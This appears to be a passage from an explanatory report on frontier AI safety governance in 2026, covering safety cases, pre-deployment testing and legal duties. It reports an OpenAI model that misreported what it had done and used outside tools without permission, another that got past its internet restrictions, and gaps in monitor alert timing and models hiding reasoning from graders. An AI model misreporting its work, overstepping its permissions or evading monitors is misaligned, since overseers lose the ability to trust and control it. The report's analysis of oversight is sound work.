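Less than a month later, OpenAI cancelled the release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the new model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

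OpenAI based its decision on the model's conduct, not on a new dangerous ability. The company hopes to train the same base model again and use it for later versions.

OpenAI probably gave up less by withholding the new model than it would have a few years earlier. Customers could already use GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the new model would not have been good for them. An agent that misreports its work is a bad product as well as a risk. A model that customers love but that also helps criminals would be a harder test of OpenAI's willingness to withhold a release.

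In a separate decision, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them got past its internet restrictions on 20 September. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on a later OpenAI post, says the stoppage lasted 11 days. OpenAI has since built a central control that can cut off a research task's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Someone still has to give that order. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so the agent could keep working for an hour before the 35 seconds began. OpenAI's later guidelines propose pausing a dangerous run automatically.

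### Safety cases

A safety case can combine the test results, safeguards and residual risk in one argument. British regulators first used safety cases formally for nuclear power in 1965, and engineers now also write them for aircraft, military equipment and medical systems.

The main claim for the file agent might be that it is safe enough for 10,000 uses a day. To support this, the developer would argue that wrong deletions are rare, using the retests as evidence, that customers can restore their folders, and that staff would notice a rise in deletions and could switch the agent off. The developer also has to explain why the evidence supports each claim, for example why the test tasks resemble what customers will ask for.

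*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says that AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until the system goes out of use. AI safety researchers mostly write about the moment of release, and argue that a finished model is safe because tests found no dangerous behaviour.

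Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, not because test flights didn't crash. Engine makers test what happens when a bird hits the engine, but only as one step of many. If developers wrote the file agent's case at release, they would begin with the retests, but if they started it during design, they would first ask whether the agent needs permission to delete files at all.

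They also object to how some AI safety cases connect claims with evidence. One published example claims that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and puts test results directly beneath that claim, with no argument connecting them. Readers can't see what the author assumed, such as that the testers tried as hard as an attacker would.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that developers should write safety cases. He thinks the format encourages bad reasoning and would rather developers focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues accept that a safety case can become a "paper safety" exercise that only confirms a decision already made. They answer that a good one would gather evidence about risks throughout development, which is largely what Greenblatt wants.

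Their criticism is fair about choices that developers control, such as what training data to leave out and what tools to give an agent. But the comparison with engines is limited because nobody can predict how a change in training will affect a model the way an engineer can calculate how a thicker blade will behave. The argument for deployment will probably have to rely more on tests of the finished product in AI than in aviation.

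OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases on 29 September. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines ask developers not to reward a model for cheating during training, to track whether it recognizes tests, and to halt progress if that recognition reaches set limits. Automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, because rewarding a model for harmless-looking thoughts may teach it to hide the others. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did.

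These rules start before release, as Feakins and colleagues want, but they cover only reinforcement learning. They don't apply when employees or customers use the finished model.

### Testing before internal use

In 2026, agents attacked outsiders while their developers were still testing them, yet many release rules assume that a model becomes dangerous only when the public gets it. Employees may also give a new model access to the company's code, messages and computers. A badly behaved model could then leak secrets or interfere with its own monitors, even if the company never releases it.

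OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to customers, with a safety review between stages. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet know how the model behaves. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Once employees start using a model, it needs wider access, so it matters more that the model itself behaves well.

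Reviews before internal use take time, and employees are useful testers who can recognize and report odd behaviour. But a developer can keep much of this benefit by first giving the AI to a few employees, without connecting it to important systems. OpenAI says it "may" take these decisions to its Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear how many reviews anyone outside the project will check.

Testing a model means running it, so even a review before employees use the model comes too late for some risks. In their voluntary October guidance, the US agencies therefore recommend a risk assessment before every training run or evaluation as well as before release. They say work should start, or resume after an incident, only when the organization's leaders are satisfied with the results of the assessment. They also advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in how the agents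 are isolated.

The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar view four days earlier in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which warns that AI progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk and that risks now emerge during development. The institute proposes working with developers and its American counterpart on technical practices and controls that could later become formal standards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but the institute says it isn't trying to impose requirements.

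### Legal duties to test AI models

The European Union requires adversarial testing of the most capable AI models by law. Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes a model has if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, carry out and document adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the models against cyberattacks. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

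Article 55 doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of tests. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail, and companies that follow it write down the level of risk they consider acceptable.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company intends to meet the European code and a Californian law on advanced AI. If the residual risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI won't release the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why, and what might later make that judgement wrong. At least every six months, it considers whether to update its report on its most capable models.

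This document covers much smaller disasters than the *Preparedness Framework* does, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It also covers the manipulation of public opinion, but OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and expects monitoring after release to be more useful than tests beforehand.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce the risk of catastrophic harm, and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Publication lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises, although the company still chooses most of the tests and thresholds.

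On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. The Associated Press reported that each company agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The auditor could check whether a company followed its own release rules, which would be useful when executives can override their safety advisers. But the accord is voluntary, and the government can't enforce it in court.
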